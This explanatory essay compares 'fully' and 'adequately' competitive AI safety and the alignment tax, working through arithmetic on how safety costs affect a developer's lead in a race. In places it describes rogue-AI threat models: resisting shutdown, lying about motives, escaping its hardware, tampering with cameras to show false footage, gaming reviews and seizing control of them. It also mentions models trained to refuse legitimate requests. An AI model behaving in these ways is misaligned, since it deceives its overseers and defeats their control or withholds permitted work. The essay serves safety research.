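# Fully competitive and adequately competitive AI safety: which standard is needed to prevent loss of control

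## What the two standards say and where they come from

Making an AI system safe takes time and money, and sometimes reduces its performance, so a developer who invests in safety can fall behind competitors who do not. Researchers who worry that humans could lose control of advanced AI disagree about how small this disadvantage must be before competition stops being dangerous. Fully competitive safety would let a careful developer keep pace with even the most reckless rival, all the way up to the most powerful AI that anyone could build. Adequately competitive safety need only make the disadvantage small enough that humans do not lose control, given the rivals who actually exist.

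Anthropic's delay in training its next model illustrates the choice involved. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the AI company had pushed the training back by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (its learned settings) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and adheres to human values. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that followed.

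Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source for an exact count, lists four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The same post reports that Amodei thought six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

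Release dates don't show that Google did less safety work than Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, makes the fair point that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date, and adds that Anthropic itself released two new models on 9 November. Companies also switch roles. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Anthropic had launched a new model six days earlier.

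### Superintelligence, rogue AI and loss of control

The names of the two standards come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's February 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which is about much more capable systems than the ones Anthropic and Google were selling in 2026. Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. The exceptions are tasks like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be vastly better. A minimal superintelligence barely meets this definition, while a maximal one is the most powerful AI agent that fully mature science and technology would allow. A maximal superintelligence may be far more capable than a minimal one.

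A rogue AI is one that seeks power in ways neither its designer nor its user intended. It might resist being shut down, lie about its motives or abilities, try to escape from the computers it runs on, or gather resources without permission. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to do so, it is not rogue under this definition, because it is doing what its makers intended. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country as its dictator intended is not rogue either, but it would become rogue if it refused to give back control of the army when the dictator asked.

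Loss of control is the outcome in which rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on Earth, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith prefers the phrase to the more common "AI takeover", which he thinks suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different aims could each take some power, keep fighting and trading among themselves, and still leave humans with none. Humans became the dominant species without any one group coordinating it, and he thinks AI systems could do the same, but faster.

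Power that humans hand over voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, does not count as loss of control in this sense. A society could let AI systems run its companies, courts and armies without losing control, so long as those systems never went rogue. The result might still be bad for other reasons. Handing over power can also make a later loss of control easier, since an AI that already does most of a company's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

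Carlsmith uses "safety" just as narrowly, to mean only the avoidance of loss of control, so misuse of AI by humans is a separate problem. Of the measures Anthropic took in November, the alignment work counts as safety in this sense, but the hold on new releases mostly does not, because Anthropic meant to keep it until it got better at detecting misuse.

### The alignment tax

Both standards limit the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money and computing power needed to make an AI system safe, plus any performance lost by doing so. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the reference wiki of the online forum LessWrong, notes that the word "tax" is slightly misleading because much of the burden is not financial. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system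 safe destroys all of its usefulness, so a developer must choose between an unsafe AI and no benefit from AI. *Alignment Tax* says the real tax probably lies somewhere between these extremes.

Carlsmith also separates the tax on creating a safe AI from the tax on using it. Six extra weeks of work before training would be a tax on creation, which a developer bears once per model. A safety method that made the finished system run a thousand times slower would be a tax on use, which applies every time anyone runs the system. He worries about large taxes on use partly because they take away the benefits people wanted from superintelligence, whether or not a rival is close behind.

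Both forum wikis credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two broad ways to deal with an alignment tax, paying it and reducing it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* divides paying it into persuading individual developers to pay and coordinating a whole group to pay together. Reducing it means either speeding up work on AI methods that are already easier to align or making existing methods easier to align.

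The six weeks in Anthropic's announcement, and the more than 100 employees whom Nolan reports the company was moving out of the teams that build its models, were a tax that Anthropic bore alone. In the announcement, Amodei also asked for a law that would extend the tax to competitors by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. The reassigned staff could reduce the tax if they found a way to do six weeks of alignment work in one. Anthropic's next model would then take less time to make safe, and so would a rival's if Anthropic shared the method.

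### Two limits on the tax

Carlsmith defines fully competitive safety as being able to scale safely to maximal superintelligence while remaining competitive with even extremely incautious actors. Incautious actors are developers willing to skip safety measures to gain capability sooner. Because they devote almost no resources to safety, a careful developer can keep up only if the alignment tax (the extra time and resources that safety requires) is extremely low.

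Adequately competitive safety means an alignment tax low enough, given the actual competitive landscape, that no loss of control results. The competitive landscape consists of who is building advanced AI, what resources they have, how far ahead or behind they are, how cautious they are, and what agreements they have with one another. Carlsmith treats full competitiveness as the limiting case of this looser standard, which he thinks is enough.

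Carlsmith had reached much the same idea six months earlier. His notes of August 2024, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, divide any goal in AI safety into six components, one of which is competitiveness. By their standard, a developer's techniques are competitive enough, even if not "arbitrarily competitive", as long as no rival, alone or together with others, causes an AI takeover with a less safe system of its own.

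The two wordings are close but not equivalent. The 2024 competitiveness component fails when someone other than the developer builds a less safe system and that system takes over. A different component covers the behaviour of the developer's own AI. The 2025 wording refers to any loss of control, whoever built the AI. It therefore also covers the case where a careful developer cuts corners, because rivals are pressing it and the tax is too high, and loses control of its own system.

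Full and adequate competitiveness differ in how far developers must be able to scale safely. Fully competitive safety would let a developer continue safely to the limit of the technology, while adequately competitive safety only has to work as far as developers actually scale. If every developer stopped at minimal superintelligence, perhaps because their own AI systems told them that they could find no safe way further, methods that would have failed one step later could still be adequate. According to the 2024 notes, no further scaling is strictly necessary, and it is reasonable to leave later steps to others. If nobody stops, the adequate standard rises as scaling continues, and if reckless developers scaled to the limit of the technology, the two standards would require nearly the same thing.

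They also differ over which rivals count. Full competitiveness requires a careful developer to be able to keep up with an extremely reckless one, whether or not such a rival exists. Adequate competitiveness depends only on real rivals, so the same tax can pass in one year and fail in another. A six-week delay is modest for a company with a year's lead over cautious competitors, but serious for one with a month's lead over a developer that skips every test. A careful developer can also fall behind without failing the adequate standard if the company that overtakes it is careful too or adopts its safety methods, because losing the lead then doesn't result in loss of control.

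Fully competitive safety describes an ability, which a developer can have and not use, so it does not by definition rule out a loss of control. Adequately competitive safety describes an outcome and does rule it out by definition, because if control is lost, the tax was not low enough. This makes the adequate standard easy to apply in hindsight but hard to apply in advance. An engineer can try to measure how much slower a safe system is than an unsafe one, but whether that margin is adequate depends on what other people go on to do. Carlsmith accepts a version of this in his notes, where he says that the system has to be safe but that success does not strictly require its builders to verify this.

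The definition by outcome also leaves open how long a loss of control must be avoided. Carlsmith says that adequately competitive safety follows from his general definition of safety, which is avoiding a loss of control. Yet he also allows that a developer could solve the alignment problem in his sense and control could still be lost soon afterwards, because the developer's solution "can't scale competitively" in a race that is still going on. These remarks are consistent only if safety means avoiding a loss of control until the problem is solved. If safety must last longer than that, the developer in his example never had adequately competitive safety. Requiring it to last longer is more useful for judging whether a given tax is low enough, because the danger from rivals does not end when one developer succeeds.

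### The other standards, and an older dispute

Carlsmith brings up full competitiveness in order to set it aside. His own definition of solving the alignment problem is more modest: humans build superintelligent agents, become able to draw safely on their main beneficial abilities, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid a loss of control. He lists fully competitive safety among five standards that this definition does not include. The other four are these:

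- Safety at all scales is the ability to build even maximal superintelligence safely, with no condition about keeping up with rivals.
- Permanent safety is a situation secure against loss of control for ever, whether because people know how to keep scaling safely or because nobody is scaling.
- Near-term safety, which he calls much weaker than permanent safety, means that no loss of control happens within some loosely defined period, such as the first few decades after the first superintelligences.
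- Complete alignment means superintelligent AI that fully shares the values its makers would hold after ideal reflection.

Only fully competitive safety builds a comparison with reckless rivals into its definition.

Carlsmith coined the two names, but people were debating the ideas behind them well before 2025. The EA Forum entry recommends a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on the claim that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. It traces the distinction between paying the tax and reducing it to a talk Christiano gave in 2020. Christiano had also argued, in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, that researchers should aim for safe systems as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by any means, which is essentially the fully competitive standard.

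## How the cost of safety works in a race

A safe system may arrive later, cost more, or do its job less well than the best system anyone could build. Whether delay or expense hurts a developer more depends on the race. A one-time disadvantage does much less damage than one that recurs with every new model.

### Late, expensive or less capable

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, names a kind of competitiveness for each shortfall. A system is date-competitive if its makers can finish it before rival systems or not much later. It is cost-competitive if it is cheap to build and run compared with its rivals, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as the best of them. Anthropic's six-week delay made its next model less date-competitive. Paying people to rate a model's answers makes the model less cost-competitive,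 and training it so cautiously that it refuses legitimate requests makes it less performance-competitive.

Kokotajlo describes three imaginary races to show why the difference matters. In the first, a single lab's AI suddenly starts improving very fast, and whoever controls it gains enough power to decide the future. Timing decides this race almost entirely, so a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 more days. In the second, the world economy speeds up over several decades and comes to consist mostly of billions of AI agents, with nobody holding most of the power. A delay of some months hardly matters there, because cost and performance decide which designs spread. In the third, rival factions spend almost a decade manoeuvring against one another, and the faction with the cleverest AI advisers wins, even if those advisers are expensive.

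A safety method can therefore be adequate for one race and inadequate for another. Kokotajlo guesses that training the most advanced AIs to hold human values would take a long time to get right but would barely raise their price or reduce their abilities, which suits the slow economic race. He guesses that iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train AIs to imitate humans and then scale them up, would be ready fairly soon but would produce more expensive and less capable systems. It could still win a race to be first if those systems were good enough to start the rapid improvement. He calls these guesses "mere hot takes", but the general point doesn't depend on them. An adequate method only has to avoid the shortfalls that would lose the race it is actually in, while a fully competitive method has to be about as early, as cheap and as capable as anything a reckless rival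 could build.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) sorts the same costs under two different headings, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A safe method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it to train an AI without losing all of that lead. A method that has to train the AI by trial and error in a complicated simulated world might fail this test, since it could cost far more than training on text. A method is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A method that teaches an AI to imitate people breaking hard problems into easier ones would fail this second test if the hardest problems need flashes of insight that no such procedure can reproduce.

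Hubinger's training test is closer to adequate than to full competitiveness, because it assumes the team has a lead and allows it to use up part of that lead. Carlsmith makes a similar division, without mentioning a lead, between "development competitiveness" (a low tax on creating a system) and "deployment competitiveness" (a low tax on using it). A system slowed down a thousandfold would not be deployment competitive.

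The alignment researcher Jan Leike describes three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay with figures from the years of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT. A performance tax is any ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version of itself. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw trained model into one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike writes that his team could later do it in three because they could reuse code and data.

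The four schemes line up roughly like this:

| What goes wrong | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Carlsmith | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe system arrives later | Date | Training | Development | Time to deployment |
| It costs more to build | Cost | Training | Development | Development |
| It costs more to run | Cost | Performance | Deployment | Performance |
| It does the job less well | Performance | Performance | Deployment | Performance |

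The rows are not fully separate, because a developer can often trade one kind of cost for another. If safety makes a system a thousand times slower, users may have to wait, which Kokotajlo would call a loss of performance, since he includes speed in performance. If extra hardware can make up the time, the cost is money instead.

Leike uses this kind of exchange to measure lost performance as the extra computing power the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers, but only for a tenth of its tasks, the essay gives a tax of 40%. The figure should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

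### Costs that end and costs that recur

None of the four schemes specifies how often a developer has to pay for safety, which matters at least as much in a long race. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as a ratio between spending on safety and spending on capability, and lets this ratio change as a technology grows more powerful. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, builders can keep using fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than anyone first had in mind. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each change in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every transmission slightly less efficient.

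Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to start low, because a weak version can't do much harm. He expects it to rise to a peak while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe, then settle at a long-run level once they have nothing important left to discover. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most to whether people will manage to meet the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak comes and how long it lasts. He puts the long-run level last, though he thinks competition has the most time to act at that stage.

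Leike's experience with GPT-3 suggests that the cost of safety was becoming once-and-done. Most of the development tax did not depend on the size of the model, and the time tax fell by two thirds. But Leike warns against projecting this forward, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, particularly once they do work that humans struggle to evaluate. Making the old procedure faster won't help develop those techniques.

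Christiano would count an alignment method as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment research and on the overhead of running a safe system falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. The absolute amount can keep rising as long as the total rises faster. If alignment took $10 million of a $100 million project and later $40 million of a $1 billion project, its cost would have quadrupled but its share would have dropped from 10% to 4%. In the talk slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) likewise asks for an aligned version of each AI that is nearly as efficient as the original and stays so as the ingredients of AI improve.

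In an older post, archived on the website Arbital, Christiano hoped for an even better result, a modest overhead that does not grow with capability. His idea is to confine the time-consuming oversight to training. A person with several AI assistants might spend hours judging a decision that the AI being trained made in a minute, but the finished system acts on what it has learned and needs no extra time.

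The overseer doesn't have to judge every trial during training either. Suppose the AI receives an easily measured reward R in every trial, such as the amount of money it earned, but what matters is the overseer's careful judgement A. In a small fraction ε of the trials, the overseer works out A and gives the AI an additional reward of (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then R + ε × (A − R)/ε, which equals A, just as if the overseer had judged every trial. If ε is 1%, the overseer judges only one trial in a hundred. But rarer corrections have to be larger, so if R is a poor guide to A, the reward varies too much for the AI to learn well from it, and the overseer has to step in more often. Christiano presents his case for small overhead as informal, and it leaves out the effort of finding a method of oversight that works.

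In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October preprint, Canale (2026) expresses the falling share in a form that researchers can try to measure. Canale writes the burden of keeping one kind of failure below a fixed level as aN^α, where N is the model's capability and a is a constant. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety is proportional to N^(α−1). This share shrinks towards zero when α is below 1, stays the same when α is 1, and grows without limit when α is above 1. Christiano's criterion corresponds to an exponent below 1, and his fixed overhead to an exponent of 0.

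Canale also gives a reason to distrust early signs that the share is falling. Different failures, such as flattery or cheating on tasks, can have different exponents, and the largest exponent among the failures that developers correct eventually dominates the total. This is hard to detect in small models, because the fastest-growing burden may still be a small part of the total. In one simulation with invented numbers, a fit to the early sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, so the share seems to be falling, but one of the burdens grows with an exponent of 1.15 and eventually uses the whole budget. Canale has taken a few measurements on openly available models and makes no claim about which exponents hold for the most advanced systems.

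The share might also fall but level off above zero. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations. Pushing the model in the safe direction reduces its capability to the extent that the two directions overlap, and the paper defines the tax rate as the square of that overlap. The rate is zero when the directions are at right angles and a quarter when they are 60 degrees apart. Part of the tax vanishes as models get larger and have more room to keep the directions apart. The rest depends on the structure of the data, so a larger model doesn't remove it. The proof assumes that models represent such properties as straight directions, so it shows how a permanent tax could arise but not that real models have one.

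### An example with invented numbers

Whether a safety cost recurs makes a large difference, as simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows. A reckless developer spends nothing on safety and doubles its capability every four months. A careful rival starts four months, or one doubling, ahead and would grow just as fast if it also spent nothing on safety.

Divide time into four-month periods, and let f₁ be the fraction of its growth that the careful developer gives up for safety in the first period, f₂ the fraction in the second, and so on. After n periods its lead, in doublings, is

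1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The rival draws level when the fractions add up to 1. Five patterns of cost give very different results:

| What safety costs the careful developer | Total cost if the race never ends | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A single delay of 3 months | 0.75 doublings | 1 month remains for good |
| 10% of growth in every period | Unlimited | Gone after 40 months |
| 25% of growth in every period | Unlimited | Gone after 16 months |
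| 25% in the first period, then half as much each time | 0.5 doublings | 2 months remain for good |
| 25% divided by the number of the period | Unlimited | Gone after about ten years |

A steady 10% loss of speed eventually sets a developer back more than a single three-month delay. The delay looks the most dramatic to an outsider because the developer stops completely, while the steady loss might be hard to notice from one month to the next. After 30 months, the steady loss has also put the developer three months behind, and the developer continues to fall further behind after that.

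In the last row, the careful developer gives up 25% of its growth in the first period, 12.5% in the second, 8.3% in the third, and so on towards zero. This meets Christiano's criterion, but the developer still loses its lead in the 31st period, when it is giving up less than 1% of its growth, because the fractions shrink too slowly for their sum to stay below any limit. This matters little in practice, though. If the careful developer began two doublings ahead instead of one, the same pattern would take more than 500 years to eliminate the lead.

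Canale's power laws are more favorable than that last row. With any exponent below 1, the share shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each doubling, so the total loss has a limit, though that limit can still exceed the lead. A fixed overhead, with an exponent of 0, halves the share at each doubling and roughly matches the row in which two months remain. With an exponent of 0.6, which Canale found for protecting small text classifiers against attack, each doubling multiplies the share by about 0.76. Starting from 25%, the losses would add up to about 1.03 doublings, just enough to use up the lead after a little over four years.

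So the size of the tax at any one moment is a poor guide to whether it is adequate. The developer has to compare its lead with the total progress it loses over the whole race. If the race in the example ended after two years, a steady 10% loss would leave the careful developer 1.6 months ahead, and its tax would have been adequate in that respect. If the race never ended, the same tax would eventually use up any lead. Even a 1% loss would remove a one-doubling lead after 100 doublings, or about 33 years.

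This also affects what full competitiveness requires. Carlsmith's definition covers AI up to the most powerful that anyone could build, so the race is finite, but nobody knows how many doublings it contains. "Extremely low" could mean a 5% loss if ten doublings remain, but would have to mean much less if a thousand do. Cotton-Barratt's low ranking of the long-run tax makes most sense if capability has almost stopped growing by the time the tax settles. If capability is still growing, the tax's long-run level eventually matters more than its peak.

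Kokotajlo argues qualitatively that long and short races both pose problems. He worries that some unaligned AIs will cut ethical corners that aligned ones won't, and that over a long competition even small advantages of this kind will decide who wins. But if everything depends on being first, nobody has time to align their systems. He therefore suggests hoping for a race in between, where timing matters moderately.

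### Losses of level and losses of growth

The recurring losses in the example reduce the growth rate, but a percentage quoted for a safety method often refers to a one-time loss of capability. Suppose the careful developer's systems are always 10% less capable than they would otherwise be, but improve at the normal rate. Its lead then shrinks once, by about 18 days. If its systems cost twice as much to run, and capability means work done per dollar, the loss is a full doubling. That would use up the whole lead immediately but would never grow. In the Arbital post, Christiano says that society could probably cope if aligned AI were 10% or even 100% more expensive. He is referring to a one-time loss, so his remark doesn't conflict with the much worse results in the rows for steady losses of growth.

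However, a loss of level can turn into a loss of growth. Leike points out that customers can switch easily between AI providers, so a company that is 10% more expensive could lose many of them in the long run. If the company was using their fees to fund its next model, its growth slows too. The same can happen when AI systems help to build their successors, since less productive systems delay every later generation.

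Leike considers a milder case, in which AI systems do only the alignment research for the next generation. If that research would normally take 1% of the cost of developing the new system, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a developer might well afford. But he says this works only if the new generation's own performance tax is not much higher than the old one's. Otherwise the taxes compound across generations.

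A delay also sets the leader back further when AI research speeds up. In the example, the leader loses three quarters of a doubling by pausing for three months. If research later sped up so that the rival doubled every two months, the same pause would lose the leader one and a half doublings, more than its whole original lead. At that speed, the leader would find it much harder to stay ahead through a sudden peak of the kind Cotton-Barratt describes, when nearly all new work has to go into safety for a while.

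The arithmetic also assumes that cutting the budget by a quarter cuts growth by a quarter, which is too pessimistic if the last researchers added to a project contribute less than the first. It assumes that safety work never helps capability, but according to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred its aligned InstructGPT models to raw models of similar size. A rival that copied the leader's discoveries would catch up faster than the table shows, and one that suffered a serious accident might fall further behind. The careful developer also may not know its fractions. Cotton-Barratt notes that safety comes in degrees and that people who understand a problem poorly may be very unsure how much spending would reduce the risk to a given level.

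Being overtaken, even by a reckless developer, does not by itself mean loss of control. The new leader's AI would still have to go rogue and then defeat everyone else, including a careful developer only weeks behind. A positive number in the last column of the table doesn't guarantee safety either, because a developer that sees its lead shrinking may cut corners before the lead is gone.

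## The case for aiming at fully competitive safety

To judge whether a safety tax is low enough, a developer has to compare it with its lead. But nobody can measure the tax of a method that researchers have only sketched, and Christiano's argument for a stricter target starts from this problem. *Desiderata for AI alignment* lists three properties he wants in any method for building safe AI. The method should be secure, meaning the AI never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, even in the least convenient circumstances. It should be scalable, meaning it works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. And it should be competitive, meaning developers don't have to do extra engineering for each new application, use much more data or computation, or give up AI techniques they would like to use.

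Together these come close to what Carlsmith later called fully competitive safety. Without the requirement of competitiveness, the safety problem would be trivial, because anyone could avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead.

### Why an unknown cost invites optimism

Christiano thinks researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but can't tell how far an uncompetitive one will fall short. Suppose a method is safe only if developers never let an AI carry out plans that people can't understand. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up whatever such designs might achieve. Refusing is clearly a disadvantage against a rival who approves, but the size of that disadvantage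 depends on how often incomprehensible designs beat comprehensible ones, and nobody will know that until such an AI exists.

Christiano says that researchers in this position can easily be too optimistic when they judge that a method will probably be all right. Holding the method to a yes-or-no requirement leaves less room for wishful thinking. For a similar reason, he wants methods that work with a very wide range of AI techniques. A method that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in unforeseen ones too.

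In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes how he applies the requirement. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. He rejects the algorithm if he finds even one such story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, or in which the algorithm is uncompetitive.

He starts with an AI that predicts what cameras would record if it carried out each possible plan, while people rate the predicted videos. Because the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras so that they show false footage people like. So he adds AI assistants to point out consequences that the raters missed. This fails too if the AI's knowledge of events the cameras can't see, such as what code a computer is running, comes from a model of the world too complicated to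 divide into pieces the assistants can check. Developers who refused to use that model would not be competitive, because its predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute. Developers who did use it could again have their cameras hacked without being able to tell.

Without the competitiveness requirement, refusing to use the model in this example would count as a solution, and the research could stop there. Because of the requirement, Christiano moved on to a third family of algorithms, called imitative generalization, in which developers search only for models of the world that people can understand with AI help. He then found a story in which the simplest versions of these algorithms also fail.

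The yes-or-no test is worse, though, at separating cheap methods from expensive ones than at catching methods that impose a ceiling, where a safe AI could never do certain things at any price. Christiano writes in the same essay that an argument on paper might show that alignment makes the AI's task harder by no more than some fixed factor. Somebody would still have to measure that factor, because it would matter a great deal whether the aligned AI was 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive. Suppose that capability means work done per dollar in the race with invented numbers, where capability doubles every four months. An AI that is 1.01 times as expensive then sets its developer back by less than two days, and one that is 101 times as expensive by more than two years.

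### Why every added cost makes agreement harder

Christiano's second reason is that if reliable control makes an AI less efficient, developers and users have to choose between the two, and the most efficient systems will belong to whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps to people who want an unaligned AI. A cautious developer can't prevent this by using a less efficient method unless others use it too. Christiano thinks that is hard to arrange even within one country. It is harder between countries, because a government that holds back its own AI industry risks falling behind a less careful one.

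He described the same pressure from inside a company in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Suppose an algorithm's outputs are especially likely both to make money and to contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody understands why. A company that uses the outputs does better business but runs some chance of catastrophe each year. If it refuses to use them, its competitors can make that money instead, so the people who accept the risk end up steering the world. If the chance were 2% a year, a company that took the risk would probably come out ahead in any single year, but the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would be about one in three.

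This is a good reason to reduce the efficiency lost to safety, but it doesn't show that the loss must be zero. Christiano himself writes that society will eventually be able and willing to accept some efficiency loss to align AI reliably, and that a larger loss makes coordination harder. Cutting the loss from 80% to 10% might make an unworkable agreement workable, whereas cutting it from 1% to 0.1% might change very little. Developers also have selfish reasons to keep their own systems under control, so they would accept some loss even without an agreement. They would probably accept too little, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

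An agreement can be hard to keep because of its cost, but also because governments and rival companies can't see whether everyone is complying. They might find it easier to enforce an expensive measure that outside auditors can check, such as a compulsory waiting period, than a cheap change to a training method that leaves no visible trace. A researcher who looked only at cost could prefer the measure that is harder to enforce.

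### Methods that stop working

Methods that don't scale also have to be replaced when they stop working, and finding a replacement takes money and time. Christiano gives the example of an AI that learns from a reward that only roughly matches what people want. It may behave well while it is weak, but it is likely to fail once it becomes sophisticated enough, unless developers make the reward more sophisticated too. They then have to decide repeatedly how much to spend on alignment and how much on capability, when they could have paid for alignment once.

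In the interview with Filan, Christiano explains why such a method can look better than it is. He compares the AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the manager reviews the work once a week, the employee may fake the numbers for that week. The manager can fix this by also penalising anything that looks bad a month later, since the employee will expect to be caught. Extending the period fixes every problem seen so far. The remaining failures either take longer than the review period or are permanent ones in which the employee gains control of the reviews. These failures will differ somewhat from all earlier ones, so people will find it hard to judge whether the latest extension is enough.

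Researchers still have this worry about current methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human abilities. It also quotes Amodei, who thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

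Christiano accepts that continuing research would be affordable if it stayed modest compared with spending on capability, but he doubts that anyone can know in advance that it would. He argues that people who expect alignment to become easier with more computing power should at least be able to explain how the extra power would help. A precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal for a scalable method.

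He told Filan that he expects AI systems to eventually do almost all of the work on alignment, which gives some support to the people he is answering. How hard it would be for alignment to keep up would then depend on whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research, and on whether people could trust the AI systems doing the alignment research.

### Whether it is possible

These arguments would be of little use if fully competitive safety were impossible. Christiano sees no fundamental obstruction so far, and says it is very hard to tell in advance what is possible. If an obstruction exists, he wants researchers to find it and understand it in detail. They could then concentrate on the difficult part of the problem, and society could start building the institutions it would need if safe AI were always less competitive than unsafe AI.

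In 2021 he guessed that researchers had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious deception and resistance. He admitted that the estimate rested largely on optimistic intuitions, and he called feasibility one of his biggest concerns about his approach.

A tax of exactly zero looks unattainable. People think slowly and have to be paid, so an AI that waits for human approval will get less done with the same time and money than one that doesn't. Testing a model before release occupies staff and computers that could be working on the next model. Some testing is worth doing for performance alone, because developers learn how to improve the model, but beyond a certain point more testing only improves safety. Restricting an AI's access to money and the internet limits the harm it can do, but also makes it less useful to its owner.

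Christiano allows safety to use some resources, but asks that its share shrink towards zero as AI improves. He also hopes to confine slow human judgement to training. So the resources safety needs count against his view only if their share won't shrink. Human time may be one such resource. Suppose people need two weeks to test each new model. If a model takes 16 weeks to build, testing adds an eighth to the time. If AI systems cut the build time to four weeks, the same two weeks add a half. AI testers could remove most of the delay, but only if people had already found a way to trust them.

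Someone could also accept that efficient aligned AI is possible in principle, but expect it to need more resources in practice for many messy reasons. An AI that has to account for complicated human values is more complex than one with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and complexity makes software harder to design, maintain and protect. If an AI answers to a human controller, attackers can also try to deceive the controller. And each time developers redesign the system, they have to check that it is still aligned. None of these difficulties is a fundamental obstacle, so Christiano's research could end without either a fully competitive method or a proof that none exists. It might show that certain approaches fail, but those would be a tiny fraction of all possible designs.

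Christiano's aims are more modest than this objection assumes. He told Filan that he mostly wants an AI that tries to do what its user wants and isn't working to push humans aside, and that the AI doesn't need to understand human values in depth. This removes some of the complexity, but the controller is still a target and developers must still check every redesign.

He also thinks that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why none exists, and that worst-case alignment resembles such a problem. But in the same passage he describes the "real" alignment problem as a messy practical one. The untidy costs belong to that practical problem, so his optimism about a clean answer doesn't extend to them.

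A short forum post, *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, claims more generally that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is probably another agent that would achieve more of it unsafely. The post does not prove this. A weaker version is true because safe agents are a subset of all agents, so the best safe agent can't be more effective than the best agent overall. But the two might be equally effective, or differ by only a thousandth of a percent.

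Even if a better unsafe agent is possible, a rival also might not be able to find it or afford it. Developers in a race choose among the systems they can build that year, which are a small fraction of all possible agents. This defence is weaker near the limits of technology, where developers could build almost anything that is physically possible. Carlsmith's definition extends to that limit, so the claim that a better unsafe agent exists is a bigger problem for fully competitive safety than for a method that only has to last for the next few generations of AI.

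A commenter on the post suggests that every agent is probably essentially safe below some capability threshold, not far above the average human's, and that more and more agents are unsafe above it. If so, developers could measure a tax close to zero on weak systems and learn very little about the tax on stronger ones.

### How much depends on success

Christiano asks for fully competitive safety as a research target. He doesn't claim that only fully competitive safety can prevent a catastrophe. In a later comment under *My research methodology*, he tells a more pessimistic reader that the new alignment technology he hopes for might remove 25–50% of the total risk from misalignment. He says more of their disagreement comes from how likely "winging it" is to work for long enough that early AI systems completely change the situation, which he thinks is much more likely than the reader does.

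Other figures he gave in 2021 support the same conclusion. He told Filan that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of its value. If only his strict solution could prevent such a failure, and it had at most a 50% chance of success, the expected loss would be about half or more, rather than 10–20%.

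By a rough calculation, he must expect other methods to avoid disaster more often than not when researchers don't find the strict solution. Suppose the strict solution always works if they find it. The entire 10–20% loss then has to come from the 50–75% of cases in which they don't, so alignment would fail in between 13% (10 out of 75) and 40% (20 out of 50) of those cases.

But he did not lower the target for research. He told Filan that he cares a lot about making his AI as effective as any other, and that this is probably the biggest difference between his view of the problem and Yudkowsky's.

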